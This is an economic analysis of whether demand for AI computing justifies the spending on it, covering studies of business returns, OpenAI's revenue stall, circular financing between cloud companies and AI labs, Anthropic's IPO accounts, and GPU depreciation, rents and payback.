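If businesses get little from AI, they may eventually stop paying for it, even if cloud companies report strong sales now. The study most often cited for this concern is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. It became famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. *The GenAI Divide* drew on a review of over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations, and 153 survey responses from senior managers at four industry conferences.

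The 95% figure is weaker than it sounds. It covers AI tools built for a specific business task, and a tool counted as a success only if it reached full use and had a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had succeeded, so one in four of those that ran a trial succeeded. That rate is not unusual for new business software. By contrast, about 40% of the organisations had deployed a general chatbot, and employees at over 90% used chatbots for work, often through personal accounts. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

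Larger surveys have produced similar but less dramatic results. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of almost 2,000 people, 39% said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Both surveys rely on managers' impressions, and few companies measure such effects carefully.

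The Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard avoided that problem in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. The effect on their earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 1%. This is the most careful of the four studies, but it measures outcomes for workers, and employers could have gained without any change in workers' pay.

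All four mostly cover the chatbots and assistants of 2023 to 2025, before agents took over much of programming. In March 2026, however, S&P Global wrote that market analysts still could not connect spending on AI with "appreciable returns", although the cloud companies were benefiting. Customers' behaviour since then counts against the more pessimistic readings, because businesses that got nothing for their money in 2025 would have been unlikely to multiply their spending in 2026 unless they were still experimenting or afraid of falling behind. Those motives probably explain why some businesses spent more, and they may also explain the hyperscalers' spending.

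### The stall at OpenAI

The clearest warning about demand came in the first week of December 2026. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Huxiu reports that in October OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

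The figure comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the run rate as subscription income plus a projection of what customers will spend on usage, which could be optimistic. But the figure fits the rest of the evidence. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, up about 50% from the quarter before. If sales rose steadily at that pace, the yearly rate at the end of September would have been about $49 billion.

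An outside estimate also shows the stall. The data company TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, found that the run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, while OpenAI was introducing GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9% in the eight weeks from 2 October. (It puts the run rate itself somewhat higher, at $56 billion.) The slowdown may not show in OpenAI's accounts for a while, because revenue that stayed flat at $50 billion a year throughout the fourth quarter would still come to $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

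Two months is a short time, and the cause of the stall matters more than its length. The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. OpenAI replied that its advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the rate of its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, before the stall. If customers preferred models from Anthropic or Google, total demand for computing may have kept growing while OpenAI lost share. Forlini reports that Google's newest model was gaining users on OpenRouter. When customers move from ChatGPT to Claude, the hyperscalers as a group lose little, but any company that built its data centres mainly for OpenAI has a serious problem.

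Alternatively, spending on AI may be levelling off, with OpenAI the first to be affected. The cloud companies' third-quarter results cannot rule this out, because they cover the period only up to 30 September, almost exactly when the stall began. Their next results, due in early 2027, should help, as should those of Anthropic, which went public in November. If Anthropic and Google grew in the fourth quarter by at least as much as OpenAI fell short, customers were switching. A slowdown at all three would be the first real evidence since 2023 that demand was weakening across the market.

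Neither result would show that the demand will last for the life of the data centres. Showing that would require figures on how much the same customers spend from year to year. If businesses that began paying in 2024 are spending more in 2027, after the novelty has worn off and at prices that cover the full cost of the computing, they have probably found AI worth the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have these figures and could publish them. The cloud companies' long contracts will provide a slower test as they come up for renewal, mostly towards the end of the decade.

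## How much of the demand was paid for by the builders themselves

An AI lab may pay its cloud bill partly with money that the cloud company invested in it, an arrangement critics call circular financing. If most of the demand since 2023 came from such deals, the cloud companies' sales would be poor evidence that anyone else wanted the capacity.

### How the money goes round

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers. If supplying the computing costs the cloud company $5 billion, it reports $8 billion in revenue and $3 billion in profit. The $10 billion is not recorded as an expense, because the company exchanged it for shares, which it lists as an asset.

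The cloud company can record the payment as revenue because the lab used the computing and paid for it. But no outside customer has paid anything, and the cloud company has $7 billion less cash than it started with. It gains overall only if its shares in the lab are worth more than $7 billion.

A chip maker with a high profit margin gets a better deal from the same arrangement. If its chips cost a quarter of their price to make and the lab spends the whole $10 billion on them, the chip maker ends up with a $10 billion stake for $2.5 billion in cash.

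The lab's sales to outsiders reduce how much of its $8 billion bill investors have to fund. Sales of $2 billion would in effect cover a quarter of the bill, and sales of $8 billion would cover all of it, leaving aside the lab's staff and other costs. In the second case, the cloud company owns part of a customer that can pay the bill without investors' money. A lab that doubles its computing every year also has to double its outside sales, or it will need investors again.

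### The main links

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, over $13 billion by 2023, came closest to returning entirely to the investor as cloud spending. Press reports at the time said that much of the 2023 money came as credit for Azure, which OpenAI could spend only with Microsoft. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and added another $4 billion in 2024, and Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025.

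These sums, about $24 billion in total, limit how much of the early demand the builders could have paid for. Microsoft, Amazon and Google took in roughly $400 billion in cloud revenue in 2023 and 2024, so even if the labs had spent every dollar on the builders' cloud services within those two years, it would have been about 6% of that revenue. The sums were much larger relative to AI revenue alone. Microsoft's entire AI business was bringing in $13 billion a year in January 2025, and OpenAI was one of its biggest customers.

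Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy or rent its chips. It put $100 million into CoreWeave in 2023, and in 2025 agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else, in a $6.3 billion deal. In September 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The technology news site The Information described Nvidia as "a kind of central bank" to dozens of such companies (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*).

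The later deals are far bigger, and most pair an investment with a promise to buy computing. The table lists their terms in billions of dollars, taken from Parekh, MZ (2026), a former Microsoft salesperson who writes about company filings, and Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The figure for Google's pledge comes from the investment site Parameter. The last column shows the largest share of each promised purchase that the supplier's own money could pay for.

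| Supplier and lab | Investment | Promised purchases | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | over 13 | 250 | about 5% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Amazon and Anthropic (April 2026) | up to 25 | 100 | 25% |
| Google and Anthropic | up to 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to 5 | 30 | 17% |
| Total | 133 | 680 | 20% |

Suppliers could therefore fund about a fifth of these purchases. The labs have to find the other four-fifths from customers or from other investors. (Nvidia also pledged up to $10 billion to Anthropic alongside Microsoft, which would raise the total slightly.)

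Oracle's contract with OpenAI carries a different risk, because Oracle has to build for one customer whose revenue in September 2025 was a small fraction of what it had promised to pay. Press reports that month put the contract at $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027. Oracle has no known stake in OpenAI, although both are partners in Stargate, so Oracle itself would supply little of that money.

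### Two customers in the backlog

The labs' promises now make up about half of the big clouds' backlog. The percentages below come from an unsourced chart that a user posted on Binance, which would be weak evidence on its own. The backlog totals, in billions of dollars, are mostly those Evans collected for early 2026. AWS's total includes the $100 billion that Anthropic promised in April, and Oracle's excludes the $85 billion it added in the spring.

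| | Backlog | Share from OpenAI and Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 627 | 49% | 307 |
| Oracle | 553 | 54% (OpenAI alone) | 299 |
| AWS | 464 | 51% | 237 |
| Google Cloud | 462 | 43% | 199 |
| Total | 2,106 | 49% | 1,042 |

Oracle's amount is almost exactly the reported $300 billion contract, and Google's matches the $200 billion that Anthropic promised it. The total also agrees with The Information's finding that the two labs accounted for around half of a $2 trillion backlog. Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, dismissed such worries because each hyperscaler has a "broad and diverse customer set", but that describes their current revenue better than their backlog.

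OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, which MZ calculates was 11.2% of Microsoft's cloud revenue. MZ puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's cloud growth at between 20% and 46%. A widely repeated claim that OpenAI accounted for 69% of the growth in Microsoft's main cloud division is wrong, because it divides the $17.2 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid in 2025 by the division's $24.8 billion growth that year, as if OpenAI had paid nothing in 2024. For Google Cloud, MZ uses a UBS estimate of the labs' share of revenue and puts their share of growth at 40% to 53%. These are large shares for one or two customers, but on MZ's estimates other customers accounted for about half the growth or more at each company.

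How firm the backlog is depends on the contract. MZ, who spent years selling Azure, says customers usually commit to the largest total they can to get a bigger discount, and schedule most of the use for the final years. If they fall short, the supplier can bill them for the shortfall but usually uses it to negotiate the next contract. As evidence of late scheduling, MZ cites the average remaining life of AWS's contracts, which rose from 4.0 years to 6.4 in the year to June 2026. That rise implies that the new contracts average nearly eight years, whereas a ten-year contract used evenly would average five.

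Microsoft began warning investors about "potential renegotiation of commitments" in the quarter when OpenAI's $250 billion commitment entered its backlog. The share of the backlog it expected to turn into revenue within a year also fell from 40% to 25%.

### From cash to debt

The hyperscalers paid for most of the early data centres out of operating cash, which kept the risk with their shareholders. Using their own cash also made the circular deals less dangerous, because there was no lender to repay if an investment failed. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, shrank as that spending grew.

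Bonds filled part of the gap. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms issued $79 billion of bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%.

Private credit, lending by specialised funds instead of banks, also grew. In *Financing the AI boom*, the BIS found that such funds had lent AI-related firms over $200 billion, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. The average loan was $169 million, nearly twice the average for other firms. But the interest margin was almost the same, at 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, so lenders thought AI firms about as risky as other borrowers. Shareholders were meanwhile paying prices that only exceptional profits would justify. The BIS concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating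 future cash flows.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because a lender cares only about repayment and does not share in a borrower's exceptional profits. In addition, the BIS data cover firms in AI, big data and cloud technology generally, so the $200 billion does not measure lending for data centres.

Leases are harder to trace. A developer borrows to build a data centre and rents it to a hyperscaler, which then doesn't have to pay for construction up front. The BIS annual report notes that these long leases often contain exit clauses, that companies disclose their terms poorly, and that borrowers may pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Meta has a similar arrangement in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will put up 20% of an expected $41 billion and rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Its partners and their lenders must raise the other $33 billion or so.

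Suppliers can also help finance chip purchases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would back their resale value for the lenders holding the safer debt. Because Broadcom would provide a guarantee instead of cash, it would bear a cost only if something went wrong.

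The companies have also sold shares. In January 2026 the BIS thought this would be slow and expensive, but by June Google was planning to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reported that Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October. Oracle expected net capital spending of about $70 billion in its current fiscal year and planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity, according to Aesop Academy (2026). It would need more if customers did not supply or prepay for many of the GPUs.

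In August the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would all have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* that the agency did not expect a recovery until 2029. The agency generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capital spending will grow more slowly from 2028, so if 2028 is disappointing, the companies would have to borrow for more years.

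### The results of October 2026

Third-quarter results moved most of the companies towards that forecast. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, after reaching $60.8 billion in the 12 months to mid-2024. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European Commission fine and from stocking up on parts for its TPU systems, and selling those systems should bring in cash later. Of the four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the quarter.

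Alphabet had also signed purchase commitments of $924 billion and had $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Some of this covers energy and inventory for resale, but the total is about five times its planned capital spending for 2026. With that much under contract, Alphabet cannot cut back quickly if demand weakens.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the next day, wiping out $500 billion of market value, in what Chittum called the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. The difference may partly reflect spending, since Microsoft was the only one of the three still generating cash, but Alphabet and Amazon had also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, and Microsoft had beaten them. Google's search revenue grew 12%, against the 15% analysts expected. Search profits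 pay for much of Alphabet's building, so slower search growth worries shareholders more when the company has no spare cash.

A smaller episode on 8 October suggested that investors tie suppliers closely to their largest customers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $50 billion a year, well below the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. Investors had reached the higher figure by adjusting OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales through cloud partners. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding It Up* that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, but cautions that the timing does not prove the Financial Times report caused the falls.

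### Is this ordinary vendor finance?

Defenders point out that suppliers have long helped customers buy their products. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers lend to airlines. A supplier often understands the customer's business better than a bank does, and can take the product back and resell it if the customer fails.

Financing your own customers works well when they fail one at a time. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new carriers. When the carriers failed together, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales, and the market filled with second-hand equipment. Half of the cloud companies' backlog depends on two labs in the same business, so their position is closer to that of the telecoms equipment makers than to that of a carmaker lending to car buyers.

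The second defence is that the labs' sales have grown so much that the suppliers' money no longer matters. OpenAI's record only partly supports this. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in one year, almost twice everything it had invested in the company by 2023, so most of that money must have come from elsewhere. But OpenAI still owed $6.0 billion of it in June. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), from the German site dasTECHNO, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which include a share of revenue as well as computing, at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that is right, they took up most or all of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter, leaving little from customers for its other suppliers or its staff.

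### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic offers better evidence, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed them on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Some were calculated from growth rates and percentages.

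| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.4 | $0.57 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

At the end of the early period, customers' payments covered at most 40% of Anthropic's computing bill, and investors, including Amazon and Google, covered the rest. By the second quarter of 2026, customers were paying Anthropic more than twice what it spent on computing. It made an operating profit of $974 million and no longer relied on investors to cover that bill.

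The cash figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held almost $132 billion, so it had used only about $9 billion of investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. At the end of 2025 it had therefore used roughly $13 billion, not much more than the approximately $11 billion that Amazon and Google had invested by early 2025. The builders' money could have covered most of Anthropic's losses through the end of 2025, but not its spending since.

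Some of Anthropic's customers are not fully outsiders. Microsoft uses Anthropic's models in its office assistants, and some of the largest start-up customers rely on investors' money. Anthropic does not publish enough to separate these customers from the rest.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the quarter before, after rising 144% in the second quarter, while its computing bill rose 77%. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes to computing rented at short notice. A company that pays extra for such capacity probably has customers waiting for it, so the loss doesn't suggest weak demand. But it left Anthropic less able to pay its suppliers without help.

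The larger worry is Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure, which total $895.4 billion, with some running to 2045. About $214 billion of that is conditional or comes with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The contracts with the three big clouds are firmer. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. It must pay Google and Amazon for any shortfall, and it can cancel Microsoft's capacity only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver. These terms are much stricter than the flexible ones MZ remembers.

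Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most pay by use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, around 1% of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. The cloud companies' backlog from Anthropic therefore depends largely on sales that its customers have not committed to.

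Anthropic can pay what it owes in the short term. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

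The share sale is good evidence that investors outside the circle will fund Anthropic, which makes it less dependent on Amazon and Google. It is weaker evidence of demand, because Anthropic can pay its cloud bills with new shareholders' money, as it did with Amazon's, without gaining any customers. The sale also raised the value of the builders' stakes. Parameter estimates that Alphabet owns about 14%, which would be worth over $200 billion at the sale price, several times the most Alphabet has pledged to invest. But Alphabet can't spend that gain without selling the shares, and their price depends on the same expected Anthropic sales as Alphabet's cloud contracts with the company.

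### Who would bear a loss

How a data centre is financed determines who loses money if it ends up worth less than it cost. For example, a site that cost 100 might be worth 60 after its main customer leaves.

| Arrangement | Hyperscaler loses | Developer loses | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler owns it, using cash or its own bonds | 40 | – | 0 |
| Developer owns it, with 80 borrowed, and the hyperscaler uses an exit clause | 0 | 20 | 20 |
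| The same, but the hyperscaler has guaranteed a value of 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The early data centres mostly belong in the first row. If they lose money, the shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will bear the losses, which those companies can afford. But many people own these shares through pensions and index funds, so the losses would spread well beyond technology investors. American stocks make up about 64% of one leading index of world shares, according to the BIS.

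Later capacity increasingly belongs in the other two rows. Losses on that capacity would fall on developers, bondholders and private credit funds, and on the pension funds and insurers that invest in them. The BIS says construction and engineering contractors are also at risk, because they have weak finances and would lose work as soon as the hyperscalers cut back. Oracle and the neoclouds are more exposed than the largest hyperscalers because they have borrowed more relative to their other business.

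Circular deals make a supplier's loss larger by concentrating it. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose its stake of roughly 25%, whatever OpenAI then owed it and most of a $250 billion order at once. According to MZ, Microsoft would easily survive this, and a renegotiation is more likely than a default. After a renegotiation, OpenAI would stay in business, and Microsoft would have to find other customers for the capacity or leave some of it unbuilt.

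If Anthropic's sales fall short, it still owes the three cloud companies their minimum payments for any capacity they deliver. Its shareholders, including the investors who bought shares in November, get only what is left.

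## Whether the early chips earned their cost before they aged

The profit or loss on a data centre depends largely on how long its chips keep earning money, because computing equipment is about two-thirds of the cost. People who argue about this often mean different things by a chip's life. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run. Its useful life is how long the owner assumes it will last for accounting purposes.

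Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers, which bring in $18 billion a year after running costs. If its accounts spread the purchase over six years, the servers cost $10 billion a year and the company reports a yearly profit of $8 billion. If they spread it over three years, the servers cost $20 billion a year and the company reports a yearly loss of $2 billion, although the cash is the same.

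If the servers keep earning for six years, the total profit is $48 billion on either schedule. If they stop earning after three, the company loses $6 billion in total. On the longer schedule, it would first report $24 billion in profit over those three years and then write off $30 billion.

### How long the chips work

Accelerators seldom wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Azure had retired the V100 after eight. Delta, an American university supercomputer, had to replace only six of its 1,056 newer Nvidia cards. The annual replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100, released in 2020, and 0.82% for the H100, released in 2023, though the H100 figure is based on only about two failures in five months.

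A much higher failure rate of 9% a year comes from a misreading of Meta's paper on Llama 3. Meta counted the faults that interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s, and most memory faults need only a restart. The claim that heavy use destroys a GPU in one to three years is also poorly supported. *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar, 2025) takes it partly from an unnamed Google architect, and Zeoli traces it to a single post from 2024.

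Kshirsagar's other argument is stronger. A working chip can still become obsolete if newer ones do the same job far more cheaply.

### Changes in the accounts

Between 2022 and early 2024, the hyperscalers all either lengthened their estimates of their servers' useful lives or kept estimates they had already lengthened. The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) lists several of these changes.

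| Company | Useful life of servers | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | 2023 |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years | 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 |
| Amazon, for part of its equipment | 6 to 5 years | January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 |

Microsoft announced its change before ChatGPT appeared, so it was not trying to make its AI spending look better. But until then it had mostly run conventional servers, which age more slowly than accelerators.

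Amazon and Meta were buying much the same chips, but on the same day Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of its servers and Meta extended that of its own. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributed the shorter life to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The change reduced its 2025 net income by $1.0 billion. Amazon's decision to retire some equipment early had also cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to its annual report for that year on CapEdge. Meta's extension raised its 2025 net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

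In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent 65% of its technical infrastructure outlay on servers and network equipment, which it still depreciates over six years, and 35% on data centres, according to remarks Fitzgerald quotes. If the data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years, last 20 on average, every $100 of this spending adds about $12.60 a year in depreciation: $10.80 for servers and network equipment and $1.75 for data centres. Cutting the life of the servers and network equipment to three years would raise the total to about $23.40.

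The assumed lives of buildings matter less, but companies are changing those too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Microsoft planned to extend the lives of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years, which would also reduce its reported capex. This is probably because a lease can count as a purchase on credit if it covers most of a building's life, and fewer leases will cover most of 25 years.

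### Burry's criticism and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, attacked these useful lives in November 2025. In a post quoted in The Wealth Advisor's *'Big Short' Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*, he called lengthening them "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that companies buying Nvidia's products in bulk should not have been lengthening the useful lives of their equipment, because Nvidia was releasing new products every two to three years.

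Burry estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028 this would overstate Oracle's profits by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

Burry's total is plausible if the chips last only three years. The five companies spent $381 billion on capex in 2025. If two-thirds of that bought servers that last three years but are depreciated over six, the companies would understate depreciation on the 2025 purchases alone by $42 billion a year, or about $127 billion over the three years Burry considered. If the servers last five years, that total falls to about $25 billion.

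The charge of fraud is harder to support, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume for their equipment and anyone can recalculate the depreciation with different ones. Burry also treats the time between chip releases as the life of the older chips. Companies can keep using older chips after better ones come out, as airlines do with aircraft, although the older chips may earn less.

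Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately found a new customer for them at 95% of the original price. Amazon's Andy Jassy later put the life of AWS's chips, servers and network gear at five to six years. All three executives had a commercial interest in these claims. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also made their case harder when he spoke about Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. He said that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away" (quoted by Dubach).

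Nvidia also argued that old chips move to less demanding work as they age, from training to inference and then to general scientific computing. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar replied that this works only if buyers at each stage can absorb the chips before the next generation arrives. He doubted they could, given that Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year. He also noted that operators short of power have a reason to remove old chips, since newer ones do more work with the same electricity.

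Replacing old chips with new ones can earn more from limited power, but the gain is easy to overstate. If new chips would earn $4 an hour on the power that old ones use to earn $2, replacing the old ones adds only $2 an hour. Installing the new chips at a site with spare power adds the full $4, so an owner with such a site will usually keep the old chips running.

### Rents and resale prices

Rents are a direct test of these arguments. Hourly rents for an H100 began at about $4.70 in 2023 and soon passed $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. The table's figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, except the one for September 2026, which is from Zeoli. The composite index combines prices from across the market. The contract column gives the middle of the usual range for one-year deals.

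| | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.35 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | – |

The contract price fell 43% in two years, much as the critics expected, but they did not expect it to then rise 38% in five months while Blackwell chips were arriving in quantity. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

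A100 rents fell over a longer period. AWS charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and Zeoli estimates the 2026 rent at $1.02 to $1.58. The drop is partly due to comparing a hyperscaler's list price with the prices of cheaper suppliers. Kshirsagar wrote in late 2025, when A100s rented for about $1.35 an hour, that rents barely exceeded running costs. Zeoli's estimate of about $0.40 an hour for power and space contradicts this, since it leaves the owner with about two-thirds of the rent.

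Before late 2025, neoclouds had many more free GPUs, including old ones, and cut prices to rent them out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By March 2026 on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. In August CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it arranges some rentals and sells price data, but the rise in prices is visible in what customers paid.

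Demand from AI agents explains part of the recovery. Memory prices also rose so steeply that some operators delayed new clusters, which left more customers for the old ones. A planner in 2023 could hardly have counted on that. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a more lasting reason, that older chips remain useful for running freely available models, although Ornn too sells GPU price data.

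Resale prices are less reliable than rents. The National Law Review cites reports that H100 systems traded at less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Yet Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reports that suppliers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100 card in July 2026, about what CoreWeave had paid for its own. Buyers may not have paid those prices, and few large owners can sell anyway. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that loan agreements at CoreWeave and two other neoclouds forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

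### A payback sum for an H100 bought in 2023

Suppose a company buys an H100 in late 2023 and switches it on in January 2024. Zeoli puts the price at $40,000, including the chip's share of the server, network and storage.

The chip also needs a share of the building and its power supply. Epoch AI's figures imply about $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so its share is about $20,000. Recovering that over 20 years with a 10% return takes about $2,300 a year. Electricity and cooling add about $1,000 at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Allowing $700 for repairs and staff brings the running cost to $4,000 a year, or $0.46 an hour, whether or not anyone rents the chip. Then

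yearly earnings = rent per hour × 8,760 × share of hours paid for − $4,000

A company renting out chips by the hour might fill 70% of the hours, as Zeoli assumes. Customers on contracts pay even when the chips are idle, so 95% is more realistic for contracts. The table uses SemiAnalysis' composite index for hourly rental and assumes that contracts renew every January at the going rate.

| | Hourly rental: rent | Hourly rental: earnings | One-year contracts: rent | One-year contracts: earnings |
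|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.73 | $25,000 | $2.80 | $19,300 |
| 2025 | $3.16 | $15,300 | $1.95 | $12,200 |
| 2026 | $2.80 | $13,200 | $1.78 | $10,800 |
| Total | | $53,500 | | $42,300 |

On these assumptions, the chip earned back its price within three years, whether it was rented by the hour or on contract. If the owner required a return of 10% a year, hourly rental was still enough by the end of 2026, but contract rental was about $4,300 short in 2024 money. To close that gap, the chip would have to rent for $1.23 an hour in 2027, roughly half the contract price of April 2026.

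The next table changes one input at a time in the contract case, which assumes a rent of $2.40 (the April 2026 price) from 2027.

| Change | Earnings by end of 2026 | Time to recover the price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $42,300 | 2.8 years |
| Price of $50,000 instead of $40,000 | $42,300 | 3.5 years |
| Running costs doubled | $30,300 | 3.8 years |
| 70% of hours paid for | $28,000 | 4.1 years |
| Switched on in January 2025 | $23,000 | 3.1 years |

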